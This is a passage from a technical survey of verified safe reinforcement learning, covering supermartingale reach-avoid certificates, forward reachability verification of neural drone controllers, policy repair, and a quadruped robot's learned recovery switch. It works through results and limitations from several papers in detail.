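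This example is simple enough to solve exactly. The standard formula for such a walk gives a failure probability of $\frac{4-1}{4^5-1}=\frac{3}{1023}$, so the true success probability is 99.7%. The certificate's bound on the failure probability is correct but about four times the true value.

Any base between 1 and 4 satisfies the fourth condition, and larger bases prove higher probabilities, from 93.75% with base 2 to about 99.6% with a base just below 4. The proved probability is still below the true one, partly because $V$ is above zero at the goal. Žikelić and colleagues therefore rescale a finished certificate so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest value on the initial set is 1. With base 3, rescaling raises the unsafe value from 81 to 121 and the proved probability to 99.2%. As the base approaches 4, the rescaled bound approaches the true probability.

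### Why the conditions are enough

The proof tracks a score $X_t$ along a single run. The score equals $V(x_t)$ until the run reaches the goal or $V$ reaches $\frac{1}{1-p}$. If the run reaches the goal first, the score drops to 0 and stays there. If $V$ reaches $\frac{1}{1-p}$ first, the score stays at that value.

**The score never rises on average.** While the run continues, the fourth condition lowers the expected score by at least $\varepsilon$ per step. Resetting the score to 0 at the goal, or capping it at $\frac{1}{1-p}$, can only lower it further. After either change, the score stays constant. A random sequence that never rises on average, whatever has happened so far, is a *supermartingale*. A gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game is an example.

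A run ends with probability 1, because the score cannot go below zero and falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average. The expected number of steps is therefore at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon\le 1/\varepsilon$, which is 7.5 in the example.

**A large rise is unlikely.** For a supermartingale that is never negative and any level $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb P\Big[\sup_{t\ge0}X_t\ge\lambda\Big]\;\le\;\frac{X_0}{\lambda}.$$

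Suppose a gambler starts with £1, can't go into debt, and stops on reaching £81. The game is not in her favour, so her expected wealth is never more than £1. If she reaches £81 with probability $q$, that outcome contributes at least $81q$ pounds to her expected wealth, so $q\le\frac1{81}$.

The score starts at 1 or less by the second condition, so it reaches $\frac{1}{1-p}$ with probability at most $1-p$. The third condition makes the score at least $\frac{1}{1-p}$ throughout the unsafe set, so any run that enters this set before the goal must have reached that level. All other runs end at the goal, so the probability of reaching the goal safely is at least $p$.

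The argument applies to each starting state separately and requires $\varepsilon>0$. If $\varepsilon$ were 0, a robot that never moved would satisfy the fourth condition, because its $V$ would never change. Older barrier functions for random systems allow $\varepsilon=0$ and can be used to prove only that the system probably avoids the unsafe set.

If there is an unsafe set, the method can only prove success probabilities below 1. For $p=1$, the third condition would require $V$ to be infinite on that set, which is impossible because a continuous function on a closed, bounded region has a finite maximum. This limit applies even though a policy may succeed with certainty, for instance if the disturbances are too small to push it into an obstacle. If the unsafe set is empty, the third condition disappears, and the same argument proves that the system reaches the goal with probability 1.

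### Training and checking in a loop

Nobody can write $V$ by hand for most systems with a neural policy, so Žikelić and colleagues search for it with a learner and a verifier.

1. PPO trains an initial policy, with a reward of 1 in the goal region and −1 in the unsafe set.
2. The learner trains a network for $V$ on a grid of states. Its loss is positive wherever $V$ breaks one of the conditions.
3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole region.
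4. If a check fails, the learner adds the states where it failed to its training data and trains both networks again. The verifier then uses a finer grid.
5. The loop stops when every check passes or time runs out.

The first condition holds automatically because the last layer of the network cannot produce a negative number. For the second and third, the verifier divides the region into small cells and propagates bounds through the network to find the highest or lowest possible $V$ in each cell.

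The fourth condition is the hardest to check because it involves an average over disturbances and must hold at infinitely many states. To bound the average at each grid point, the verifier splits the range of disturbances into pieces, takes an upper bound on $V$ for each piece, and weights it by the piece's probability. To cover the states between grid points, it uses *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function can change. If $V$ has a Lipschitz constant $L_V=9$, moving the state by 0.01 changes $V$ by at most 0.09.

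Suppose every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point $\tilde x$. Between the two, $V$ differs by at most $L_V\tau$. The next states differ by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$, where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the constants for the dynamics and the policy, so the average of $V$ after the step differs by at most $L_VL_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. The verifier therefore demands a larger drop at each grid point:

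$$\mathbb E_\omega\big[V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),\omega))\big]\;<\;V(\tilde x)-\tau K,\qquad K=L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big).$$

If this holds at every relevant grid point, the fourth condition holds at every state where it is required.

This check can require a very large number of grid points. Suppose $L_V=9$, the other two constants are 1, and $V$ falls by 0.1 on average at every grid point. Then $K=27$, and $\tau$ must be below about 0.0037. If distance means the sum of the differences in each coordinate, as it does in the paper, a square with sides of length 2 needs about 290,000 points, and a cube with sides of the same length needs about 530 million. To reduce the number of points needed, the learner's loss also penalises large Lipschitz constants in both networks.

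### Three tasks with two state variables

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on a linear system with limited controls, an inverted pendulum, and a robot that must get past two obstacles. All three tasks have only two state variables. In the main test, they trained the initial policy with PPO for 100 iterations. They compared their method with one that first ignores the unsafe set and proves that the policy reaches the goal, then works out what the resulting function implies about safety. In another test, they trained the initial policy for only 20 iterations and let the loop repair it. The table gives the highest probability proved.

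| Task | Arrival first, safety afterwards | Both together | Repair of a weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | failed |
| Two obstacles | failed | 90.4% | 80.9% |

The loop could not prove anything about the weak policies when it trained only the certificate. When it trained the policy too, it repaired the policy for the linear system in four rounds and the one for the obstacles in three, but on the pendulum it stopped without success after seven. Žikelić and colleagues report no running times except a limit of three hours per attempt.

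A failed search may have missed a valid certificate or used too coarse a grid, so it does not show that the policy is bad. When the search succeeds, the probability it proves is only a lower bound on the true one. On the linear system, starting from the weak policy led to a higher proved probability than starting from the better-trained one, probably more because of how the search went than how good the final policies were.

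Two of the tasks are fairly easy. In the linear system, the initial set is two thin strips that touch the goal region. In the pendulum task, about 44% of the initial set lies inside the goal region, so runs that start there succeed immediately. The obstacle task is a better test because the robot starts near the left or right edge and has to reach the centre, with obstacles above and below it. The guaranteed success probability for that task is 90.4%, so the probability of failure could be as high as 9.6%.

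### Probabilities closer to 1

Raising $p$ makes the certificate steeper. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, point out that $V$ has to rise from at most 1 to at least $\frac{1}{1-p}$ between the initial set and the unsafe set. If the shortest distance between them is $D$, then

$$L_V\;\ge\;\frac1D\Big(\frac1{1-p}-1\Big).$$

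They use the logarithm of $V$ as the certificate instead of $V$ itself, so the certificate only has to rise from 0 to $\log\frac1{1-p}$. The table shows the smallest possible Lipschitz constants for $D=1$.

| Required probability | Ordinary certificate | Logarithmic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 13.8 |

In the row of cells, $V$ jumps from 27 to 81 over the last step, while its logarithm rises by the same 1.1 at every step. The fourth condition becomes

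$$\log\mathbb E_\omega\big[e^{W(x')}\big]\le W(x)-\varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the logarithmic certificate and $x'$ the next state. For a given function, this is harder to satisfy than an ordinary average, because the exponential gives rare large rises more weight. In practice, Badings and colleagues found that the lower threshold on the unsafe set more than made up for this. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants and refine the grid only where a finer one could change the result. With these changes, they proved success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

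### Between the time steps

Like the sampled checks in PS2-RL, a certificate in discrete time says nothing about what happens between two steps. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, remove this limit for systems that change continuously under random noise. With one state variable, such a system has the form $dX=f\,dt+g\,dW$, where $f$ is the average rate of change, $g$ the strength of the noise, and $W$ here stands for Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The average rate of change of $V$ is then

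$$\mathcal GV=f\,V'+\tfrac12g^2\,V'' .$$

The condition on the expected drop now requires $\mathcal GV$ to stay below a negative constant until arrival. The second term of $\mathcal GV$ appears because equal random pushes to either side raise the average value of a function that curves upwards. With $V=x^2$, no drift and $g=1$, $V$ grows at an average rate of 1 even though the average of $x$ stays constant. A certificate for a system without noise would not account for this growth.

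As before, if $V$ is at most $\alpha$ on the initial set and at least $\beta$ on the unsafe set, the probability of success is at least $1-\alpha/\beta$. Neustroev and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two lower levels of $V$ inside the goal region to bound the probability that the system stays there after it arrives.

They tested the method on two systems with two state variables each, a pendulum and a system whose noise grows with the size of its variables. Training needed about 3 checks of about 15 seconds each for the pendulum, and about 11 checks of about 21 seconds each for the other system. The method verifies a given policy but does not train one.

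### Putting the check into the training loss

In the work described so far, training and checking are separate, and a network that does well on sampled states may still fail the check. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the training loss. The method divides the state space into cells, computes the worst possible violation of each condition in each cell, and uses a weighted sum of these violations as the loss. When the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere, so no separate verification is needed. During training, the method splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass easily.

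Kong and colleagues used the continuous-time conditions. To test how far the method scales, they used a system that resembles Neustroev and colleagues' second example and can be extended to any number of variables. They kept the policy fixed and set the target probability at 95%.

| State variables | Cells | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
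| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Neustroev and colleagues' method ran out of memory with three variables. The new method handles a system with five, but that system has simple linear drift, and the computation required still grows steeply with the number of variables.

Training a policy together with its certificate worked on systems with up to three variables. The hardest case was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to change safely from near-hover to forward flight. Proving a success probability of at least 95% took almost 23 hours. All simulated runs of the finished policies succeeded, so the true probability is likely higher than the proven bound.

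For ten variables, Kong and colleagues sample a million random states instead of checking every state, and adjust only the last layer of the certificate network until the conditions hold at all the samples. This took 94 seconds and gave a bound of 99.9994% on the success probability. However, the bound is valid only if the conditions also hold between the samples, and the method guarantees only, with very high confidence, that the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of the state space.

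That exception is larger than it seems, because in ten dimensions a cube that spans 41% of every variable's range takes up only about 0.013% of the volume. The proof requires the supermartingale to decrease on average at every state a run may visit, so if many runs pass through such a region, the true success probability could be far below the stated one. The ten-dimensional result is therefore a much weaker kind of guarantee than the five-dimensional one.

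### A different function for each step

A single function that has to serve at all times may need a very complicated shape. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, use a separate function $R(x,i)$ for each number $i$ of remaining steps. Leaving aside some slack terms, which they later subtract from the bound, the conditions are:

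- $R\le 1$ in the goal region and $R\le 0$ in the unsafe set.
- With no steps left, $R(x,0)\le 0$ everywhere outside the goal region.
- At every other state, $R(x,i)\le\mathbb E[R(x',i-1)]$.

By induction, $R(x,i)$ is at most the true probability of success within $i$ steps. The lowest value of $R(x,i)$ over the initial set is therefore a lower bound on the success probability from any initial state. This bound also holds without a time limit, because every run that succeeds within $i$ steps still counts as a success.

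Mazouz and colleagues use polynomials instead of networks. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, they write it as a sum of squares, which turns the search for the certificate into a convex optimisation problem. This avoids having to verify a network, but the method as presented requires polynomial dynamics. For an aircraft model with three state variables and a fixed controller, they used polynomials of degree 6 to prove a success probability of 98% over ten steps, which took 69 seconds. The method can also design simple linear controllers. For a model of three heated rooms, it took about four hours to find one with a guarantee of 99%.

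Mazouz and colleagues also offer a version with one function $R(x)$ for all times, and they describe Žikelić and colleagues' certificate as the special case $R=1-(1-p)V$. However, the printed conditions for this version are too weak, because they require $R(x)\le\mathbb E[R(x')]$ but no strict increase, and they omit the condition for zero remaining steps. For a robot that never moves, a function that is 1 on the initial set and falls to 0 on the unsafe set meets all the printed conditions, so the theorem would imply that the robot is certain to succeed even though it never reaches the goal. Žikelić and colleagues' $\varepsilon$ rules this out, and so does the zero-step condition in the version with a separate function for each step.

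### When the model is wrong

All these proofs assume a model, including its noise distribution. In the row of cells, if the robot actually slips back with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, the average of $V=3^{\,d-1}$ rises by 13% per step, so the certificate is invalid. The true success probability is then 98.0%, below the proved lower bound of 98.8%.

A designer can make the certificate tolerate a higher slip probability by accepting a lower proven success probability. With base $b$, the average of $V$ falls as long as the probability of slipping is below $\frac{1}{b+1}$. The certificate with base 3 is therefore valid for any slip probability below 25%, and the one with base 2 for any below 33%, although it proves only a 93.75% success probability. The slip probability may vary from step to step, provided it stays below the limit whatever has happened before. A wind that keeps blowing in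 the same direction can break this condition even if slips are rare on average, because one slip then makes the next more likely. Žikelić and colleagues' method checks the conditions only for the distribution it is given and does not look for such a margin by itself. It also needs the correct dynamics, with a valid Lipschitz constant.

Sometimes the model becomes wrong only in a known place, for example when someone spills water on part of a warehouse floor. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how to reuse an old certificate in this case without knowing what the new dynamics are. Let $m$ be the lowest value of $V$ in the changed region. If $m\ge1$, the old certificate still proves a success probability of

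$$p'=\min\Big\{p,\;1-\frac1m\Big\}.$$

The formula treats the changed region as if it were unsafe. In the row of cells, if the cell at distance 4 changes in an unknown way, then $m=27$ and the guarantee drops from 98.8% to 96.3%. If the starting cell itself changes, then $m=1$ and the guarantee drops to 0%.

In the warehouse example, a policy was guaranteed to move between two rooms with a probability of at least 88%. After an unknown change in a neighbouring room, the guarantee fell to 70%. The method gives the best guarantee that the old certificate can support for every possible change in that region, but this guarantee depends on how high the certificate's values are there. Training a network as the certificate does not particularly favour high values in distant rooms that the robot rarely visits, so some guarantees fall more than necessary.

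Lutz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated floor with nine rooms and two state variables. Separate policies, each with its own certificate, moved the robot from room to room. After a change in one room, the method updated every certificate and searched for the route with the highest product of guaranteed probabilities. Averaged over seven possible changes, the guaranteed probability of crossing the whole floor was 38%. Training new certificates from scratch gave 20%, and retraining from the old ones gave 42%. A new certificate took about 15 minutes on average, roughly a thousand times as long as updating an old one.

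## Verifying a drone controller for a fixed number of steps

A supermartingale certificate can hold without a time limit, but the largest system with a complete proof in the previous section had five state variables, and a full quadrotor model has twelve. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) aim for a weaker guarantee that is easier to prove. The drone must stay out of the unsafe set for $k$ steps from every state in the initial set. Their systems contain no randomness, so the guarantee is certain rather than probable within those steps.

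### Enclosing every state the drone can reach

The proof uses *forward reachability*. It starts from the initial set $X_0$ and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It then does the same from that set, and so on:

$$\bar R_0=X_0,\qquad \bar R_{t+1}\supseteq\{f(x,\pi(x)) : x\in\bar R_t\},\qquad \bar R_t\cap U=\emptyset\;\text{ for } t=0,\dots,k .$$

Each $\bar R_t$ is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every state the drone can reach at step $t$ and possibly some it can't. If none of these enclosures overlaps the unsafe set $U$ through step $k$, no trajectory enters $U$ during those steps. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may consist entirely of states the drone never reaches. If the obstacles move in a known way, the verifier compares each enclosure with their positions at that step.

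Wu and colleagues use one neural network for the policy and another for the dynamics, so chaining them for $k$ steps forms one very deep network. Their verification tool, α,β-CROWN, bounds this network's output with linear functions. Each unit in the network is a ReLU, which outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and the line $(z+1)/2$. At $z=0$ the upper bound is 0.5, but the true output is 0, and these gaps accumulate across layers. Splitting the range at 0 removes the gap because the unit is exactly linear on each half.

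Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, had already applied forward reachability to neural policies with learned dynamics. If a policy failed the check, they worked backwards from the unsafe set to find the starting states from which the policy was still safe. They used Hamilton-Jacobi equations, which follow the shape of a set closely but scale badly with the number of state variables.

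### Why the enclosures grow

Most fast methods enclose the reachable states in a box with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose the true dynamics rotate a square by 45° at every step. The smallest such box around the rotated square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square. Each later step rotates the box and encloses it again, which widens it by another factor of $\sqrt2$. After ten steps the box is $(\sqrt2)^{10}=32$ times as wide as the original square, though the true set has not grown. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) calls this growth the *wrapping effect*.

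Boxes also don't record how the action depends on the state. If a controller corrects half of any deviation $x$, its action is $u=-x/2$ and the next deviation is $x'=x+u$. When $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $x'$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A calculation that uses only the separate ranges of $x$ and $u$ has to allow for $x=1$ together with $u=0.5$, so it gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true range has shrunk about a thousandfold, while the calculated range is about 58 times as wide as at the start.

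One remedy is to split the initial set. If the rotating square is first divided into a 32 by 32 grid of cells, each cell ends up in a box as wide as the original square, and together these boxes span about twice its width. That is 1,024 cells, but an equally fine split in twelve dimensions would need about $10^{18}$.

Another remedy is to bound several steps at once, which *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) suggests for long horizons. Ten rotations of 45° total 450°, which maps the square onto itself, so a single box around the final result is exact. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between tightness and computation, since each added step makes the network to be bounded deeper.

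A more flexible shape also helps. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, Shen and Chou (2026) write each enclosure as $c+Az$ plus a small box for the remaining error, where $z$ ranges over a fixed box. A rotation changes only the matrix $A$, so this form represents a rotated square exactly. For a simulated swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, they computed enclosures for 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in about 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs.

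Long horizons are still difficult. For Shen and Chou's enclosures of a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the median ratio of enclosure volume to sampled volume was about 1.9 at the standard horizon and 18.6 at five times that horizon. These medians exclude the 42% of cases in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

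### Training a controller that can be verified

A controller may fly well and still be impossible to verify because its enclosures widen too quickly. Wu and colleagues therefore include the enclosures in the training loss. If an obstacle occupies the interval from $a$ to $b$ and the enclosure runs from $l$ to $u$, the penalty is

$$\max(u-a,\,0)\cdot\max(b-l,\,0).$$

If the obstacle spans 2 to 3 m and the enclosure spans 1 to 2.2 m, the penalty is $0.2\times2=0.4$. It drops to zero once the enclosure ends at or before 2 m. Ordinary gradient training can reduce the penalty because the enclosure's bounds change smoothly enough with the policy's weights.

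Training proceeds in stages:

1. A standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm trains an initial policy.
2. The method splits the initial set into cells, mainly along the variables that matter for safety, such as position and tilt.
3. It encloses the states that each cell can reach after one step. While any enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, it trains the policy on the cells concerned, up to a maximum number of rounds.
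4. It stores the cells whose enclosures came close to the unsafe set and keeps them in the training loss from then on.
5. It lengthens the horizon by one step and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it reaches the target.

The cells are stored because the drone has to be safe at every step, not only the last. Without them, training for step 20 could undo what the policy had learned about step 12.

Computing a gradient through 50 steps needs more memory than a graphics card usually has. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the horizon into segments, enclose the states in a box at the end of each segment, and compute gradients only through the last segment. On lane following, 20 rounds of training with a 20-step horizon took 25 seconds with segments and 186 seconds without them. Each boundary adds some wrapping. In the rotation example, two segments of five steps would double the width, whereas ten separate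 boxes increase it 32-fold.

The staged training doesn't guarantee that every cell passes. Wu and colleagues verify the finished policy over the full horizon, keep it for the cells that pass, and group the others by the kind of violation, for example by which obstacle the enclosure touches. They fine-tune a copy of the policy for each group and verify again, repeating until every cell has a controller that passes. At the start of a flight, the drone looks up its cell and uses the matching controller throughout.

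This step mattered most for the 3D quadrotor, where a single controller could be verified for only 74.7% of the initial set, compared with 97.6% for the 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles and 96.9% with moving ones. Adding controllers raised all three figures to 100%. However, the loop is not guaranteed to end, and it cannot end if the initial set contains a state from which every policy fails within the horizon. The lookup also relies on an accurate measurement of the starting state.

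### Up to 80 verified steps

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five others, including RESPO and two Lagrangian methods. The table gives the number of steps for which they could verify the entire initial set, and the average reward. The baseline columns show the best result among the five other methods for each measure, so the steps and reward do not always come from the same method.

| Task | State variables | Verified steps, best baseline | Verified steps, Wu and colleagues | Reward, best baseline | Reward, Wu and colleagues |
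|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

Verification lowered the reward only slightly in the three middle tasks. On lane following, the reward was 44% lower than RESPO's. Wu and colleagues added a large penalty for unsafe states in that task while they trained on the enclosures, which may have made the car too cautious. On the 3D quadrotor, the reward was 16% below the best baseline's, but that baseline failed in almost 12% of sampled runs.

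The gap in verified steps arises partly because every starting state must pass. On lane following, the verifier could prove RESPO's policy safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the initial set, but for only 7 steps from the whole set. The unverified share is much larger for the quadrotors. With fixed obstacles, no baseline passed the 50-step check from more than 60.4% of the initial set, and three of the five did not pass it from any part. None of the baselines was trained to keep the verifier's bounds tight, so a low percentage may reflect loose bounds as much as unsafe flying.

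The 3D task as printed cannot be exactly the one the researchers verified, because its initial set touches the side of one obstacle and includes speeds of 5 cm/s towards it. A drone that starts at that edge and at that speed would enter the obstacle within a step or two, whatever its controller did. The printed coordinates probably contain an error.

### Ten million runs without a failure

Wu and colleagues also drew ten million starting states for each task and simulated full 500-step runs, in which their controllers never failed. If the true failure rate were $q$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-q)^{10{,}000{,}000}$, which is 5% when $q$ is about 3 in 10 million. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below that level for starting states drawn the same way.

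The bound does not cover every starting state. Suppose the 3D controller failed from a block of states that spans a fifth of the range of each of the twelve variables. The block would take up only $0.2^{12}$, or about 4 billionths, of the initial set, and ten million samples drawn uniformly at random would miss it about 96% of the time. The verifier's cells leave no gaps, so they cover such a block, but only for the first 15 steps.

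On lane following, each baseline was safe in at least 99.9% of sampled runs, but a single failure violates the requirement. Wu and colleagues cut off further decimals instead of rounding, so each baseline failed between one and 10,000 times in ten million runs.

### What the proof leaves out

For the 3D quadrotor, the proof covers 15 steps of 0.02 s, or 0.3 seconds of a ten-second run. In the 2D tasks it covers one second. A one-second proof would also succeed for the car from the first section, which cannot avoid hitting the wall after about 1.1 seconds.

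A controller that is safe early in a run can fail later. On the 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles, one baseline was safe for 50 steps from 99.9% of sampled starts, but for all 500 steps from only 84.5%. Wu and colleagues have only sampling as evidence that their own controllers remain safe after the verified steps. They regard guaranteeing safety for only a fixed number of steps as the main weakness of their approach compared with proving that the system stays in an invariant set.

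The proof also applies to a neural model of the dynamics rather than to the drone itself. The networks are small, with two layers of 16 units for the 3D quadrotor and two layers of 6 for the 2D one. The enclosures do not account for the networks' errors. If the model were off by 1 mm per step and each step amplified earlier errors by 5%, the prediction would be off by about 21 cm after 50 steps, twice the width of the moving obstacles. Gupta and Hwang account for model error by estimating its range from test data and assuming the worst error in that range at every step.

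Wu and Vorobeychik's follow-up with other colleagues, *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, uses *conformal prediction* instead. The researchers run the real system or a simulator, record how far the model's predictions were off, and choose margins that would have covered 90% of these trajectories. A new trajectory drawn in the same way then stays within the margins with a probability of at least 90%. They widen the enclosures by the margins and check them from $N$ fresh starts. If $m$ of these pass, the probability of a safe run is at least

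$$\Big(\frac mN-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the 10% that the margins may miss and $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample of starts. With their values of $N=2{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the result is at most 83%, even if every start passes. The method no longer needs known dynamics, but in return it gives up both certainty and the separate guarantee for each starting state.

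Neither method proves that the policy will reach the goal; both rely on the reward to encourage that. In the follow-up's drone tasks, RESPO could be verified for about as many steps as the new method because RESPO's drone had learned to stay roughly in place.

### Checking a robot's reactions to sensor errors

Forward reachability can also test a policy that was trained without it. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a wheeled robot to cross a room with eight obstacles in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. Their training method, VIA, limits the average cost of the worst runs. After training, they compute a range for each state in recorded runs that contains every action the policy could choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They then simulate nine actions from this range for one control interval and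 count the state as safe if none leads to a collision.

The table compares VIA with plain TD3, a standard learning algorithm, and with RCPO, which subtracts a penalty for constraint violations from the reward.

| Policy | Average cost | Runs with a collision | States that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, simulation | – | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| RCPO, simulation | 1.17 | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| VIA, simulation | 1.52 | 1.7% | 99.1% |
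| VIA, real robot | – | 8.0% | 99.2% |

He and colleagues point out that RCPO has the lowest average cost but a lower pass rate than VIA, and conclude that the check finds risks that average cost does not show. VIA also collided less often than RCPO, which supports their conclusion for these two methods. But TD3 had a higher pass rate than RCPO and nearly four times as many collisions. When VIA moved from simulation to a real Clearpath Jackal robot, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0% of runs, while the pass rate hardly changed.

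One reason is that the pass rate counts states rather than runs. A typical run has about 90 states, most of them presumably far from any obstacle, so a 99% pass rate still allows an average of almost one failed state per run. The check also looks only one control interval ahead, so it can pass a state from which a collision is already unavoidable. He and colleagues say that they prove only the range of actions, and that testing nine actions does not prove the moving robot is safe. The check takes about 2.5 seconds per state, which is too slow to use while driving.

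### Repairing a policy that fails verification

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that verifies whole trajectories after training and repairs the policy where the proof fails. The policies divide the state space into many small boxes and choose one fixed action in each, so the verifier can use the exact action without having to bound a network's output. It also encloses the motion between control steps, which Wu and colleagues' check leaves out.

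If an enclosure touches the unsafe set, ReachECO looks for a different action at that step. If no action helps, as when a car is moving too fast to stop, the method goes back one step and searches there, then another step if necessary. It records the regions from which it has ruled out every escape and avoids them in later searches. Since each box can have only one action, a solver then looks for a set of changes that satisfies all the repairs together. The rest of the policy stays the same, whereas retraining could introduce failures in places that were safe before.

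In one test, a car had to pass two obstacles to reach a goal. The original policy was safe in 1,000 sampled runs but failed verification at the third step. ReachECO changed the action in 39 boxes and produced a verified policy after 42 seconds. The sampled runs almost never entered some of these boxes. The original policy may have been dangerous there, or the enclosures may have been too wide. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell which, and the 1,000 safe runs do not resolve the question because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

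The method can sometimes prove safety for an unlimited number of steps. If the enclosure at one step lies inside the enclosure from the step before, all later states stay inside it too, so the policy remains safe. Kresse and colleagues found such an enclosure for all five policies they trained for a car that must not hit a slower one ahead. Verification and repair took 19 seconds on average.

They also proved that a spacecraft reaches its goal in a docking task. The verifier followed the enclosures for more than 850 steps, until all of them had entered the goal region without touching the unsafe set. This proves that the policy meets the full reach-avoid requirement from every state in the initial set, provided the equations of motion are right. Of the three policies they trained, one needed no repair and another needed changes in five boxes. The third had failed from about 24% of the sampled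 starts and needed changes in 3,309 boxes, less than 0.001% of the total. The longest proof took a little over an hour. All of these systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues say that handling larger systems is the most important remaining challenge.

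## A running robot that switches to a recovery policy

The proofs in the previous section assume that the equations of motion are correct and that the obstacles' positions are known. A four-legged robot running down a corridor can't rely on either assumption, because it detects obstacles only through its sensors, and its simulator only approximates how its motors respond and its feet slip. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ABS, a system for this setting that lets a Unitree Go1 robot run among obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s.

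ABS has two policies. A fast policy runs the robot towards the goal, and a learned reach-avoid value estimates whether the robot will arrive without a collision. When the estimate is that it won't, a recovery policy takes over until the fast policy looks safe again.

### The fast policy and its value

He and colleagues trained the fast policy with PPO on 1,280 simulated robots in parallel. Its inputs include the joint angles, the body's tilt, the goal's relative position and the distances to obstacles along 11 rays covering the 90° in front of the robot. Its outputs are target angles for the 12 joints. The reward increases for fast running and for standing at the goal when time runs out, and decreases by 100 for a collision. The simulated courses contained up to eight cylinders, each with a 40 cm radius.

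The researchers then froze this policy, recorded 200,000 of its simulated runs and trained a network on them to estimate

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\max\big\{g(s),\;\min\{l(s),\,V^{\pi}(s')\}\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state under the fast policy $\pi$. This is the reach-avoid Bellman equation without the minimum over actions, and the training adds Hsu and colleagues' discount with $\gamma=0.999999$. A negative value means that the fast policy reaches the goal safely.

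The switch should depend on the value conditioned on the fast policy, because the value of the best possible policy is negative wherever some policy could get through, including places where the fast policy would crash. The policy-conditioned value is also easier to learn, since training needs no search over actions and can use a fixed set of recordings.

At first, the safety margin $g$ in the training data was −1 before a collision and jumped to +1 on contact. The network learned this jump badly and failed to detect collisions at the sides of obstacles. He and colleagues therefore relabelled the last ten steps before each collision so that $g$ rises evenly from −0.8 to 1.

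The fast policy keeps control while the estimated value is below −0.05. This threshold is slightly below zero to allow for errors in the network. He and colleagues tried four thresholds between −0.001 and −0.1, and the collision rate stayed between 4.3% and 5.8%, so the exact setting mattered little.

If the value were exact and the robot could see everything, the prediction would never change from safe to unsafe during an undisturbed run, because the robot would just be following the policy to the outcome already predicted. On a real robot, the estimate changes because the robot gets new information, for example when an obstacle comes into view or a foot slips.

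### Computing the recovery command

The recovery policy receives no information about obstacles. It only follows a command that gives a forward speed $v_x$, a sideways speed $v_y$ and a turning rate $\omega$. ABS chooses the command by solving

$$\min_{v_x,\,v_y,\,\omega}\; d_{\text{goal}}(0.05\text{ s later})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat V(v_x,v_y,\omega;\,\text{goal},\text{rays})<-0.05 .$$

The value network $\hat V$ takes the robot's velocity as an input, so ABS can test how safe the fast policy would be at other velocities. Among the velocities that pass this test, ABS picks the one that brings the robot closest to the goal. Gradient descent with a Lagrange multiplier, starting from the current velocity, finds a solution within five steps.

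To train the recovery policy, He and colleagues started simulated robots at forward speeds of up to 5.5 m/s and rewarded them for quickly matching a random velocity command of up to 1.5 m/s forwards or backwards. The robots could put their knees on the ground to brake harder.

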